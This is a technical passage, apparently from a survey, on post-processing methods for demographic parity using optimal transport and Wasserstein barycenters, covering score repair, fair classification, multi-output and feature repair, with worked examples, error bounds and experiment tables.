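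Under these assumptions, the best predictor finds a person's rank within their group and applies a nondecreasing function, shared by all groups, to that rank. Only this function depends on the loss. Its value at each rank is the best single prediction for people of that rank from all groups combined, with each group weighted by its share of the population.

For cross-entropy, the shared function turns out to be the same weighted average as before. If people at a given rank have repayment probabilities $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, the mixed population repays with probability $m=p_1Q_1+p_2Q_2$. A common prediction $q$ then has the expected loss

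$$-m\log q-(1-m)\log(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $q=m$. A developer who trained a classifier on cross-entropy can therefore use the original formula unchanged.

Minimizing the absolute error of the predictions is easy to confuse with finding the $W_1$ barycenter, which minimizes how far the predictions move, but the two are separate problems. Suppose the median salaries at some rank are 50,000 dollars in group A and 40,000 in group B, with A making up 60 percent of the population. If everyone earned exactly their group's median, the common prediction with the least absolute error would be the weighted median, 50,000. Real salaries vary, and if they spread evenly over 20,000 dollars on either side of each median, the best common prediction is the median of the mixed population, 46,000, which happens to equal the weighted average of the two group medians. In general, the prediction that minimizes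 absolute error usually has no closed formula.

Feng and colleagues therefore learn the shared function from data. They fit an ordinary model for each group, convert its predictions to ranks, and pool all groups. Then they fit a single nondecreasing curve from ranks to outcomes. Unlike the averaging formula, this requires people with known outcomes, but it has the advantage that small groups share a curve with large ones.

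They tested the method by predicting the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of crime rates in 1,994 US communities, divided into four groups by predominant race. Over 100 random splits, the method had a lower prediction loss than an earlier one that moves an existing model's predictions as little as possible in squared distance, and it kept the gaps between groups small. Wang and colleagues keep the rank step but give each group its own function when the groups' distributions only have to be close, not identical.

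### Estimating the repair from data

Besides a trained model, the formula requires each group's share and the distribution and quantile functions of its scores. None of these involves the outcome $Y$, so a lender can estimate them from applicants whose group it knows, even if it never learned whether they would have repaid. This is useful because lenders observe repayment only for loans they made.

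Chzhen and colleagues' procedure uses a sample of such people who played no part in training the model.

1. Split each group's sample into two equal halves.
2. Score everyone, add a tiny random number to each score, and sort each half from lowest to highest.
3. For a new applicant, compute the score, add another tiny random number, and find its position in the second half of the applicant's own group. This gives the rank.
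4. Look up the score at that rank in the first half of every group, and return the weighted average.

Sorting a group of $N$ people takes time proportional to $N\log N$, and the lender does it only once. Searching the sorted list for each applicant then takes about $\log_2 N$ comparisons, or around 20 for a list of a million people.

Splitting the sample keeps the estimated ranks independent of the estimated quantile functions, which makes the guarantees below easier to prove. The random numbers break ties by putting people with identical scores in random order. Chzhen and colleagues suggest drawing them from a range as narrow as 0.00001 on either side of zero, which barely affects distinct scores.

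Breaking ties at random can have large effects when a model produces few distinct scores. If a decision tree gives half of a group the same score, the repair spreads those people at random over half of the common distribution. Two identical applicants can then get very different repaired scores. One person who applies twice can also get two very different scores, unless the lender stores the first random draw.

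In return, the fairness guarantees hold for any model and any data distribution. Let $N$ be the number of people in the smaller of two groups' samples, before splitting, and let $\hat g$ be the estimated repaired score. One bound averages over all the samples the lender might have drawn:

$$\max_t\big|P(\hat g\le t\mid A=a)-P(\hat g\le t\mid A=b)\big|\le\frac{2}{N+2}.$$

If the samples are equally large, this gap is exactly zero. That sounds better than it is. One sample may produce a repair that favors group $a$ at some threshold, and another a repair that favors group $b$, and here the two cancel. A lender draws one sample and uses the resulting repair for every applicant, so it needs to know the gap for that repair. The second bound limits its average size:

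$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_t\big|P(\hat g\le t\mid A=a,\text{sample})-P(\hat g\le t\mid A=b,\text{sample})\big|\Big]\le\frac{6}{\sqrt{N+1}}.$$

| People per group | First bound | Second bound | Approximate average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 19.0 points | 5.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0 | 6.0 points | 1.7 points |

The last column uses the standard large-sample approximation for sorted samples. It shows that the second bound is more than three times too large here. With 1,000 people per group, the lender should still expect approval rates to differ by several percentage points at the worst threshold. Halving the gap takes four times as many people. If one group is much smaller than the other, adding people to the larger one soon stops helping. Zehlike and colleagues give a similar warning about small groups.

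Both bounds limit gaps at thresholds but not total variation, and the estimated repair can reveal group membership. Suppose each half of the sample holds 500 people from group A and 700 from group B. The possible ranks are then multiples of 1/500 in A and of 1/700 in B, and the lookup step gives about four-fifths of A's members a repaired score that nobody in B can get. The differences are too small for any threshold to separate the groups much, but someone who knew the possible values could identify these people's group with certainty. Rounding the repaired scores to two decimals would remove most of this information.

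### How accurate the estimated repair is

Chzhen and colleagues also bound the average distance between the estimated repair and the ideal one. This distance is at most a constant times the largest of three errors: the original model's error, the error in the estimated score distributions, and the error in the estimated group shares. The last two shrink like $1/\sqrt N$, so with plenty of unlabelled data the original model's error dominates. This result needs stronger assumptions than the fairness guarantees, including that each group's score density stays between two positive limits.

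Fukuchi (2025) proves in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* that, in a broad range of settings, methods that build the constraint into training can't learn faster in the worst case than methods that train a model first and repair it afterwards. If the ordinary model's error shrinks at the best possible rate as the data grow, a repaired version can also reach the best possible rate among methods that satisfy demographic parity in the limit.

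The proof assumes that the developer has no prior knowledge of how the groups differ, and that the transport maps neither stretch nor compress any part of the scale too much. It also assumes that the maps are easy enough to learn that their error doesn't dominate the total error. Another method can still perform better on a particular dataset of limited size.

### Experiments

Chzhen and colleagues tested the repair with three kinds of model on five datasets. They trained on 70 percent of each dataset, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. The table shows their results for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The error is the mean squared error, and the gap is the largest difference between the groups' approval rates at any threshold. The middle columns show results for a competing method by Agarwal, Dudík and Wu that builds the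 fairness constraint into training.

| Outcome predicted | Forest: error | Forest: gap | Agarwal: error | Agarwal: gap | Repair: error | Repair: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime in US communities | 0.020 | 0.45 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.033 | 0.08 |
| Law students' grades | 0.046 | 0.11 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.064 | 0.02 |
| Grades in a US youth survey | 0.055 | 0.55 | 0.065 | 0.07 | 0.070 | 0.03 |
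| Grades at two Portuguese schools | 3.59 | 0.45 | 3.87 | 0.07 | 4.18 | 0.02 |
| Grades at one university | 1.31 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.02 | 1.49 | 0.01 |

The sensitive attribute is race in the first three rows and gender in the last two. For the crime data, the groups are communities with a larger or smaller Black population.

The repair has the smallest gap in every row, but also the largest error of the three methods. Its error is higher than the unconstrained forest's by between 14 percent on the university data and 65 percent on the crime data. Compared with the competing method, its gap is about 53 percent smaller on average and its error about 12 percent higher. The trade-off is larger with a linear model on the youth survey, where the most accurate competitor has a gap of 0.50 and an error of 0.156, while the repair has a gap of 0.09 and an error of 0.203.

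The error on the law school data rose by 0.018, which is more than the theorem suggests. If the predictions in both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a grade scale from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.11 corresponds to a shift of about 0.055. Removing that shift should add less than 0.001 to the squared error, so most of the increase probably comes from something else, such as estimation error or the choice of model settings, which favored small gaps over accuracy.

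Some of the reported gaps are also surprisingly small. The Portuguese data cover 649 students, so a test set has about 195. Even after a perfect repair, the two groups in a fresh test set of that size would differ by about 0.12 on average by chance, but the table shows 0.02 for the repair and 0.07 for its competitor. Perhaps the methods used the test students' own scores when fitting the repair, in which case the gap for new students would be larger than 0.02.

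### Private repair

The sorted lists contain people's scores, so publishing the repair could leak information about them. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression*, prevent this with differential privacy, which requires that replacing any one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. Their algorithm divides the score range into $k$ bins, computes the share of people in each combination of group and bin, and adds random noise to these shares. It then finds the barycenter and the couplings from the noisy shares, without using the individual records again. Using fewer bins makes the scores less accurate because of rounding, but using more leaves fewer people in each bin, so the noise distorts the shares more. The best number of bins for accuracy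 grows roughly like the cube root of the sample size. Fewer bins make the fairness guarantee stronger, though with a single bin everyone gets the same score. Xian and colleagues tested the algorithm on the crime data and on 21,983 law school applicants in four racial groups, using the true outcomes as scores to isolate the effect of the repair. Adding privacy made the results only slightly worse until they set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 or used a very large number of bins.

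## Turning repaired scores into class decisions

A lender that only approves or rejects applicants needs equal approval rates at a single threshold, while repairing the whole score distribution equalizes them at every threshold. Extra constraints usually reduce accuracy, but Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023) prove in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures* that these do not if the scores are true repayment probabilities, the scores vary continuously over an interval in each group, and the lender knows everyone's group. Under these assumptions, the most accurate decisions that satisfy demographic parity come from fully repairing the scores and approving everyone whose repaired score is at least one half.

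### Why the threshold is one half

Approving an applicant with repayment probability $q$ is a mistake with probability $1-q$, and rejecting them is a mistake with probability $q$. Compared with rejection, approval therefore changes the expected number of mistakes by $1-2q$, which falls as $q$ rises. So whatever share of a group the lender approves, it should approve the applicants with the highest scores. Demographic parity makes this share the same in every group, so the lender only has to choose one cutoff rank for all groups.

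Lowering the cutoff past rank $u$ adds people from every group in proportion to the groups' sizes. For each person added, the expected number of mistakes changes by

$$\sum_a p_a\big(1-2Q_a(u)\big)=1-2\sum_a p_a Q_a(u).$$

The sum on the right is the repaired score at rank $u$. As long as this score is above one half, lowering the cutoff removes more mistakes than it adds.

The eight applicants from the earlier tables have repaired scores of 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70 in each group, so the rule approves only the top applicant from each. If the original scores are true probabilities, the expected error rate is 30 percent, compared with 27.5 percent for the unrepaired scores. Approving the top two from each group would raise it to 32.5 percent. The second-highest applicant in group A has an original score of 0.6 and would be worth approving alone, but parity would require the lender to also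 approve the second-highest in group B, whose original score is 0.3.

### The same rule as group-specific thresholds

The repair preserves the order of scores within each group, so a cutoff on the repaired score corresponds to a cutoff on the original score for each group. If $u^*$ is the rank at which the repaired score reaches one half, the lender can use the original scores and approve members of group $a$ who score at least $t_a=Q_a(u^*)$. The thresholds differ between groups, but their average, weighted by group size, is always one half.

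Gaucher and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data. Two groups have a single feature $x$ that follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centered at −1 in the first group and at 1 in the second. The probability of a positive outcome is $1/(1+e^{-x})$ in both groups. A threshold of 0.5 on this probability selects about 16 percent of the first group and 84 percent of the second. If the groups are equally large, the fair rule selects half of each, using thresholds of about 0.27 for the first and 0.73 for the second. The error rate, calculated directly, is about 26 percent with the single threshold and 35 percent with the fair rule.

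A single threshold on repaired scores approves the same people as group-specific thresholds on the original scores, so anyone who objects to one should object equally to the other. A lender that will only make one kind of decision can set group-specific thresholds and skip the repair.

When its costs change, the lender can keep the same repaired score and move only the threshold. Suppose a default costs four times as much as a repaid loan earns. Approval then pays only if the probability of repayment is at least 0.8, and the argument above holds with 0.8 in place of one half. The same reasoning applies to any ratio of costs, so one repaired score always gives the most profitable decisions under parity.

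The result also covers measures that don't add up person by person. One is the F-score, which ignores correct rejections and is popular when positive outcomes are rare:

$$F=\frac{2\,P(D=1,\,Y=1)}{P(Y=1)+P(D=1)},$$

where $D=1$ means approval. Without a fairness requirement, the best threshold $\theta$ solves $\theta\,P(Y=1)=\mathbb{E}[\max(R-\theta,0)]$. Gaucher and colleagues prove that under parity the same equation holds with the repaired score in place of $R$. For the eight applicants, $\theta$ is about 0.32, so the lender approves two from each group.

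| Approved in each group | Expected error rate | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 42.5% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.57 |

### Several classes

A classifier that predicts people's occupations from their biographies chooses among dozens of classes. With $k$ classes, its score for each person is a list of $k$ probabilities, one per class, that add up to 1. The set of all such lists is the probability simplex, which is a line segment for two classes and a triangle for three. At each corner, one class has probability 1, so assigning someone a class amounts to moving their score to a corner.

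Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, turn this picture into a formula for the lowest possible error rate. If $s$ is a person's list of true class probabilities and the classifier picks class $i$, the probability of a mistake is

$$1-s_i=\tfrac12\,\|s-e_i\|_1,$$

where $e_i$ is the corner for class $i$ and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences over all classes. For example, moving someone with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the first corner changes the three numbers by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These changes add up to 1, and half of that is the 50 percent chance of a mistake.

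A classifier's error rate is therefore half the average distance it moves people's scores. Demographic parity requires every group to end up with the same distribution $q$ over the corners, so the lowest error rate under parity is

$$\min_q\ \sum_a \frac{p_a}{2}\,W_1(\mu_a,q),$$

where $\mu_a$ is the distribution of true class probabilities in group $a$ and $W_1$ uses the distance above. This is a barycenter problem whose solution may put mass only on the corners. The minimum is the whole error rate, whereas the corresponding formula for regression gives only the increase in error. An unconstrained classifier also has to move every score to a corner, and that already produces errors.

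With two classes, the formula gives the same result as the thresholding rule. For the eight applicants, moving three members of each group to "reject" and one to "approve" has a transport cost of 35 percent in group A and 25 percent in group B, an average of 30 percent.

If the lender can predict repayment perfectly, all scores lie at corners, and parity adds errors only when the groups' repayment rates differ. Suppose 60 percent of one group repay and 40 percent of another, equally large group. The lender would have to misclassify at least 10 percent of all applicants to reach parity. When predictions are uncertain, parity can add errors even if repayment rates are equal, because the scores may be much more informative about one group than about the other.

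### From a sample to a decision rule

The algorithm of Xian and colleagues has three steps.

1. Score a sample of people from every group, none of whom took part in training. The method doesn't need their outcomes.
2. Solve a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The unknowns are the fractions of people at each score in each group who will get each class. The program minimizes the expected error, provided that everyone gets a class and that no class's share differs by more than $\alpha$ between any two groups. Setting $\alpha=0$ demands exact parity.
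3. Turn the solution into a rule for new people.

The third step is simple if the model gives only a few distinct scores. If the solution sends 70 percent of the people at some score to class 1 and 30 percent to class 2, a new person with that score gets class 1 with probability 0.7.

When scores are continuous, a new person's score almost never matches one in the sample, so the sample's assignments can't be applied directly. Xian and colleagues prove that the best transport map then adds a bonus $b_{a,i}$, which may be negative, to a group $a$ member's score $s_i$ for each class $i$, and assigns the class with the largest $s_i+b_{a,i}$. With two classes, this is a group-specific threshold. With three, the boundaries between classes form a Y inside the triangle, and changing the bonuses moves its center. The algorithm finds bonuses that reproduce the linear program's assignments for everyone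 in the sample except a few people on the boundaries.

When some of a model's scores vary continuously and others are shared by many inputs, the algorithm first adds a little random noise to every score. This increases the error by at most the average size of the noise, summed over the classes.

For continuous scores, the gap in class shares exceeds $\alpha$ by at most order $\sqrt{k/n}$ with high probability, where $n$ is the number of people sampled from the smallest group. If a model has finitely many distinct scores, their number replaces $k$ in this bound. The excess therefore shrinks with sample size at the same rate as in the repair of single scores.

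### Experiments with several classes

Xian and colleagues tested the algorithm on four datasets, using logistic regression as the base model. For the biographies, the inputs to the regression came from the language model BERT. They compared the algorithm with FairProjection, the only other post-processing method they knew of that handles several groups and several classes. The table gives running times at the strictest fairness setting.

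| Prediction task | Groups | Classes | People or places in repair sample | Xian, one CPU core | FairProjection, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 1994 census | 2 | 2 | 17,095 | 0.43 s | 15 s |
| Income, larger census dataset | 2 | 2 | 116,515 | 2.56 s | 33 s |
| Income, larger census dataset | 5 | 5 | 116,515 | 109 s | 38 s |
| Occupation from biography | 2 | 28 | 137,698 | 797 s | 99 s |
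| Violent crime in US communities | 4 | 5 | 698 | 0.38 s | 13 s |

The algorithm reached smaller gaps than FairProjection and a better balance of accuracy and parity, most clearly for the 28 occupations. With enough data, the measured gap followed the chosen $\alpha$ almost exactly. But it didn't reach zero, and the remaining gap was larger with more groups and classes, as in the income task with five racial groups and five income brackets. Xian and colleagues suspect that the smallest groups had too few people, which is consistent with their bound.

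### When the scores aren't true probabilities

Real models only approximate the true probabilities. As with the repair of single scores, this doesn't endanger parity, but it weakens the accuracy guarantee.

Suppose the lender's model overstates every score in group B by 0.2, so that the four applicants get 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. The average score at the third rank rises from 0.45 to 0.55, so the lender now approves the top two from each group. Parity still holds, but the expected error rate rises from 30 to 32.5 percent. Xian and colleagues prove that the increase in error over the best fair classifier never exceeds the average distance between the model's scores and the true probabilities, measured by the summed distance used above. Here the bound is 20 percentage points and the actual increase is 2.5.

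The model in this example still ranks the members of each group correctly, so the only mistake is in how many people the lender approves. A lender with a fixed number of loans would avoid that mistake, because it would approve the same top share of each group even if the scores were miscalibrated. With more than two classes, miscalibration can also change which people get which class.

If the scores are calibrated within each group, the repair gives the most accurate fair decisions possible from those scores and group membership. A developer with recorded outcomes can often get closer to that accuracy by recalibrating before the repair, replacing each score with the observed frequency of outcomes among people of the same group with that score. But recalibration can't recover information the model has discarded. If the model gives a safe and a risky applicant from the same group the same score,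 no function of that score can separate them.

### Decisions by lottery

If a model produces few distinct scores, the lender may have to randomize. Under the usual rule, the lender approves everyone above the group's threshold, rejects everyone below it, and approves those exactly at it with a fixed probability. *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (2022) uses rules of this form for a different criterion, equal repayment rates among approved applicants.

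An example adapted from Xian and colleagues shows how much the lottery can lower the error rate. A lender has two equally large groups of applicants, and one third of each group will repay. The lender can predict repayment perfectly in the first group, but everyone in the second has a score of one third. Without a parity requirement, it approves only the applicants in the first group who will repay, for an error rate of 16.7 percent. Under parity, a rule that uses only group and score and doesn't randomize has to treat everyone in the second group alike, so its best option is to reject everyone in both groups, for an error rate of 33.3 percent. Approving those who will repay in the first group and a random third of the second lowers this to 22.2 percent.

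The lottery is better than the alternative by that measure, and it gives people with the same score the same chance. A fixed tie-breaker, such as the application number, would also be arbitrary, and applicants might learn to exploit it. But in this example, only one group's loans are decided by chance, while members of the other group get loans exactly when they would repay them. Someone who loses the draw also learns nothing about how to qualify next time.

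Lotteries are easier to defend when they settle a few ties at the threshold than when they replace information the lender could have collected. A more detailed model usually produces fewer ties, and with continuous scores the rule with bonuses doesn't randomize at all. A lender that would have to draw lots for much of a group therefore has reason to improve the model first.

### Models with several outputs

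Some models give each person several scores that users combine in their own ways. In *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) give the example of a college that predicts whether an applicant would accept an offer and whether they would complete the degree. As with credit score and home ownership earlier, each prediction can be independent of the group even when the two together are not. A college that repairs each score separately and sets a minimum for both could therefore still admit students from only one group.

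Li and colleagues therefore move the whole list of scores at once. They extend the optimality theorem of Chzhen and colleagues to lists, so the target is again the $W_2$ barycenter. But lists can't be ranked the way single scores can, and computing the barycenter exactly is impractical with many groups, so the method approximates it.

1. For every pair of groups, find the optimal coupling between their lists of scores.
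2. For each person, take the average of their own list and those of their partners in the other groups, weighted by the groups' sizes. The resulting cloud of points is the approximate barycenter.
3. Find the optimal coupling between each group and this cloud, and move the group's members accordingly.

With a single score, the second step reduces to the rank-and-average formula. With several scores, the total squared transport cost to the approximate barycenter is at most twice the minimum.

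The couplings cover only people in the sample. For someone new, the method uses kernel regression: it averages the repaired lists of sampled people from the same group, giving more weight to those whose original lists were similar. The bandwidth determines how quickly the weights fall with distance. A wide bandwidth blurs the repair by averaging over dissimilar people. Narrowing it reduces the blur, but the result then depends on fewer people, and the sampling part of the error bound grows.

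Li and colleagues tested the method on two image datasets, making several yes-or-no predictions per image. They predicted ten attributes, such as smiling or wearing glasses, in photos of celebrities, and five diseases in chest X-rays. Each dataset had four groups, defined by sex and age. The couplings took so much computation that the team used only 5 percent of the training images, about 8,100 photos and 11,200 X-rays. At the same accuracy, the method left smaller differences between groups than methods that repair each output separately or train a new classifier. On the X-rays, the loss of accuracy was negligible.

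They also sorted customers into market segments, with 8,068 people for training and four groups defined by sex and marital status. On this task, their method balanced accuracy and parity better than that of Xian and colleagues, even when they measured parity by class shares, which the latter method controls directly. This is surprising because making the whole list of scores independent of the group is stricter than equalizing class shares and should, if anything, reduce accuracy more. The result is probably due to the method of Xian and colleagues being optimal only for calibrated scores and large samples.

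In a final test, the outputs were representations, long lists of numbers that a model computes from an image for use in other tasks. The lists had 128 numbers for the celebrity photos and 512 for a set of 23,705 faces in five racial groups. Repairing each number on its own left the groups visibly separate in two-dimensional plots, but repairing all the numbers jointly did not. The theory offers little assurance for lists this long, because the sampling error bound that Li and colleagues use weakens quickly as the number of outputs grows. With ten outputs, halving the squared distance between a sample and the population takes about 32 times as many people, and with 128 the bound is useless for any realistic dataset.

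## Repairing input data and computing transport in many dimensions

Repairing scores affects only the decisions that use those scores. An agency that releases data to many users can't repair each user's model, but it can repair the features before release. If the repaired features $\tilde X$ have the same joint distribution in every group, any classifier that receives only these features satisfies demographic parity, however the developer trained it. A classifier trained on repaired data may still violate parity if it scores applicants on their original features.

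Predictors that use only repaired features all satisfy strong demographic parity, so by the optimality theorem none can have a lower squared error than the repaired true probabilities. Their error is usually higher, because feature repair also removes group differences unrelated to the outcome.

### One feature at a time

Feldman and colleagues match ranks in each feature separately. In their test-score example, each group's repair is a straight line, whose slope is the common standard deviation of 75 divided by the group's own (100 for women, 50 for men):

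$$\text{women: } 475+0.75\,(x-550),\qquad \text{men: } 475+1.5\,(x-400).$$

A man and a woman who both score 500 therefore get repaired scores of 625 and 437.5. Ten extra points on the test raise a man's repaired score by 15 points and a woman's by 7.5.

Real groups differ in size, so their ranks don't match exactly. For each feature, Feldman and colleagues used the smallest group to set the number of quantile buckets, divided the other groups into the same number, and represented each bucket by its median. They deleted features without a natural order, such as occupation, because these have no ranks and leaving them in would undo the repair. For instance, the census data that both Feldman's and del Barrio's teams used include a field that records whether someone is a husband or a wife, which reveals the person's sex.

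The groups can be defined by a variable correlated with the sensitive attribute instead of by the attribute itself. Feldman and colleagues give the example of the Texas law that admits the top ten percent of every high school class to the University of Texas. The law ranks students within their school, and the school attended is correlated with race.

Full repair reduced balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for people with each outcome) much more on one dataset than on the other. On the census data, where the task was to predict who earns more than 50,000 dollars and the groups were men and women, it fell from about 74 to 72 percent. On data about 1,000 German borrowers, grouped by whether they were older than 25, it fell from about 72 to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. Repairing the census data for both sex and race reduced accuracy about as much as repairing for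 just one of them, whichever caused the larger drop. The team attributes this partly to the dataset's size, which left enough people in every subgroup.

### What separate repairs miss

Repairing each feature separately equalizes its distribution across groups, but not the way the features vary together. Two features can each be independent of the group while the pair reveals group membership, as in the earlier example of credit score and home ownership.

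Suppose two features follow standard bell curves in both groups, with a correlation of 0.5 in the first group and −0.5 in the second. Each feature has the same distribution in both groups, so repairing each feature separately changes nothing. But someone who guesses "first group" when the two features lie on the same side of their averages, and "second group" otherwise, is right two-thirds of the time in each group. If a lender adds up the two features and approves everyone with a total above 2, it approves 12.4 percent of the first group and 2.3 percent of the second. The features tend to rise and fall together in the first group, so their sum varies more and more people reach a high total.

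### Moving all the features jointly

del Barrio and colleagues avoid this by treating each person's features as a single point in $d$-dimensional space and moving whole points. Points in space have no ranks, but the theory of optimal transport has a substitute. If a group's features have a density, there is exactly one map $T$ that carries them to another group's distribution at the lowest total squared distance, and it is the gradient of a convex function. On a line, the gradient of a convex function is simply a function that never decreases, so the result includes rank matching as a special case. Mathematicians usually call it Brenier's theorem, although del Barrio and colleagues note that Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán had proved a similar statement earlier.

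With two groups, the same map also gives the barycenter. If groups 1 and 2 have shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, each member of group 1 moves from $x$ to

$$p_1x+p_2T(x),$$

which is a fraction $p_2$ of the way to their counterpart. Members of group 2 travel the rest of the way in the opposite direction. Finding the barycenter of two groups is therefore no harder than finding one transport map.

For the two correlated bell curves with equal weights, the repair can be worked out by hand. In the first group, the standard deviation is 1.22 along the diagonal where both features rise together and 0.71 across it. In the second group, these numbers are swapped. The barycenter averages the two groups' standard deviations along each diagonal, so both groups end up with the same round distribution, in which the features are uncorrelated and the standard deviation is 0.97 in every direction.

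Unlike repair based on ranks, joint repair depends on the features' units. If one feature is age in years and another is capital gains in dollars, differences in capital gains make up almost all of the squared distance, and the pairing nearly ignores age. Whoever runs the repair therefore has to decide how many dollars count as much as one year.

### A bound on the loss of accuracy

del Barrio and colleagues also bound how much accuracy the repair can cost. Let $\eta_a(x)$ be the probability of a positive outcome for someone in group $a$ with features $x$, and suppose it changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. Their theorem compares the best classifier on repaired features with the best one on the original features and group membership. If $\nu$ is the common distribution, the increase in the error rate is at most

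$$2\sqrt2\,K\Big(\sum_a p_a W_2^2(\mu_a,\nu)\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Moving a person from $x$ to $T(x)$ changes the best decision only if $\eta_a(x)$ and $\eta_a(T(x))$ are on opposite sides of one half. The chance of a mistake then rises by $|2\eta_a(x)-1|$, which is at most $2|\eta_a(x)-\eta_a(T(x))|$ and so at most $2K$ times the distance moved. Averaging over people and replacing the average distance with the root-mean-square distance gives the bound. The barycenter minimizes the sum and therefore the bound, which is the main argument for using it as the target.

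For two groups, the weighted sum at the barycenter equals $p_1p_2W_2^2(\mu_1,\mu_2)$, so the bound becomes

$$2\sqrt2\,K\sqrt{p_1p_2}\;W_2(\mu_1,\mu_2).$$

The 2018 preprint instead ends with $\sqrt2\,K\,p_1p_2\,W_2^2(\mu_1,\mu_2)$, which is missing a square root and a factor of 2. The remaining $\sqrt2$ is unnecessary because an average distance never exceeds the root-mean-square distance.

The proof has a more serious gap. The theorem concerns classifiers that see only the repaired features, but the proof applies a different rule to each group. Suppose two equally large groups have identical features, everyone in one group repays, and nobody in the other does. The repair leaves the features unchanged, so the bound is zero. But the best error rate rises from 0 to 50 percent, because the classifier no longer receives group membership as an input.

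The bound is correct if group membership says nothing more about the outcome once the features are known. Otherwise it needs a second term. A classifier that uses the average of $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, weighted by group size, loses at most an additional

$$4p_1p_2\,\mathbb{E}\,|\eta_1(\tilde X)-\eta_2(\tilde X)|.$$

Even where it holds, the bound is loose. In the test-score example with equally large groups, $W_2$ is about 158 points. If each point raises the chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points, the bound allows the error rate to rise by 22 percentage points, or 16 without the extra $\sqrt2$. Del Barrio and colleagues treat the bound only as a guide to choosing the target.

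### Why some people have to be split

The theory assumes distributions with densities, but a developer has a finite sample, and the groups rarely have the same number of people. Suppose group A has two members, with values 10 and 42 on some feature, and group B has three, with values 20, 32 and 62. Each member of A has half of the group's mass and each member of B has a third, so they can't be paired one to one. The optimal coupling matches two-thirds of the first A member's mass with the first member of B and the remaining third with the second member of B.

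With equal weights for the two groups, every pair meets halfway.

| Person | Repaired value if averaged | Repaired values if split |
|---|---|---|
| A, 10 | 17 | 15 (two-thirds), 21 (one-third) |
| A, 42 | 47 | 37 (one-third), 52 (two-thirds) |
| B, 20 | 15 | 15 |
| B, 32 | 29 | 21 (half), 37 (half) |
| B, 62 | 52 | 52 |

Averaging gives each person a single repaired value, but the two groups' distributions no longer match. With a threshold of 50, a lender would approve a third of group B and nobody from group A. If the lender instead splits people across repaired values, each group has a third of its mass at 15, a sixth at 21, a sixth at 37 and a third at 52, so any rule based on these values approves the same share of both groups.

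Splitting works with any coupling, optimal or not, because the two partners in each pair always end up at the same point with the same mass. Optimality only affects how far people move. For groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people, there is always an optimal coupling with at most $n_1+n_2-1$ pairs, so the number of pieces stays manageable.

When the transport plan splits a person, the dataset represents that person as several weighted copies. A lender deciding on a real application would have to choose one of the applicant's copies at random, so splitting brings back the random decisions that also arise when scores are tied.

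del Barrio and colleagues compared the methods on the census data, using age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest on 27,325 people with their original features, then repaired the other 2,500 for testing. The ratio below is the share of women that the model predicts to have a high income, divided by the share of men.

| Repair of the test data | Logistic: error | Logistic: ratio | Forest: error | Forest: ratio |
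|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 0.50 | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| One feature at a time | 21.3% | 0.94 | 21.5% | 1.09 |
| Joint, averaged | 21.8% | 0.94 | 22.7% | 1.10 |
| Joint, split | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% | 1.00 |

The ratios of 1.00 follow from the construction and would appear with any model, so the errors are more informative. Splitting had the lowest error of the three repairs for both models. However, with 2,500 people, each error rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the differences for logistic regression could be due to chance. The forest clearly lost accuracy. Retraining it on repaired data might have recovered some of that loss, since it was trained on the unrepaired features.

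Joint repair with averaging did no better than repairing features one at a time. So on these data, the correlations between features mattered less than the mismatch left by averaging.

### Solving the transport problem

Finding the best coupling of two samples is a linear program. The unknowns are the masses $\gamma_{ij}$ that person $i$ in one group shares with person $j$ in the other, and the program minimizes

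$$\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,\|x_i-y_j\|^2,$$

subject to each person's masses adding up to their share of the group. There is one unknown for every possible pair. A version of the census data with 30,527 men and 14,695 women has about 449 million. The running time of exact methods grows roughly with the cube of the sample size, so ten times as many people take about a thousand times as long.

The usual shortcut, which Marco Cuturi introduced in 2013, adds a penalty that favors spreading each person's mass over many partners. With a penalty of strength $\varepsilon$, the solution has the form

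$$\gamma_{ij}=u_i\,e^{-\|x_i-y_j\|^2/\varepsilon}\,v_j.$$

Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the factors $u_i$ and $v_j$ by repeated rescaling. It starts with the table of exponentials, scales each row to the right total, then each column, and repeats until both sets of totals are right. Each round takes a few operations per pair and runs quickly on a graphics processor.

The penalty biases the result towards the middle. Suppose two groups are identical, each with half its members at 0 and half at 1, so nobody needs to move. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the algorithm still pairs 12 percent of the people at each position with people at the other. If a developer then moves each person to the average position of their partners, people at 0 move to 0.12 and people at 1 move to 0.88, which shrinks the distance between them by 24 percent. A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces this bias but requires more rounds,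 and eventually the exponentials become too small for the computer to represent.

Splitting each person's data point among all their partners would preserve parity in the sample even with the penalty, but it creates a separate piece for every pair. Developers therefore tend to average over the partners instead, which blurs the repair and makes it only approximately fair.

### How many people a joint repair needs

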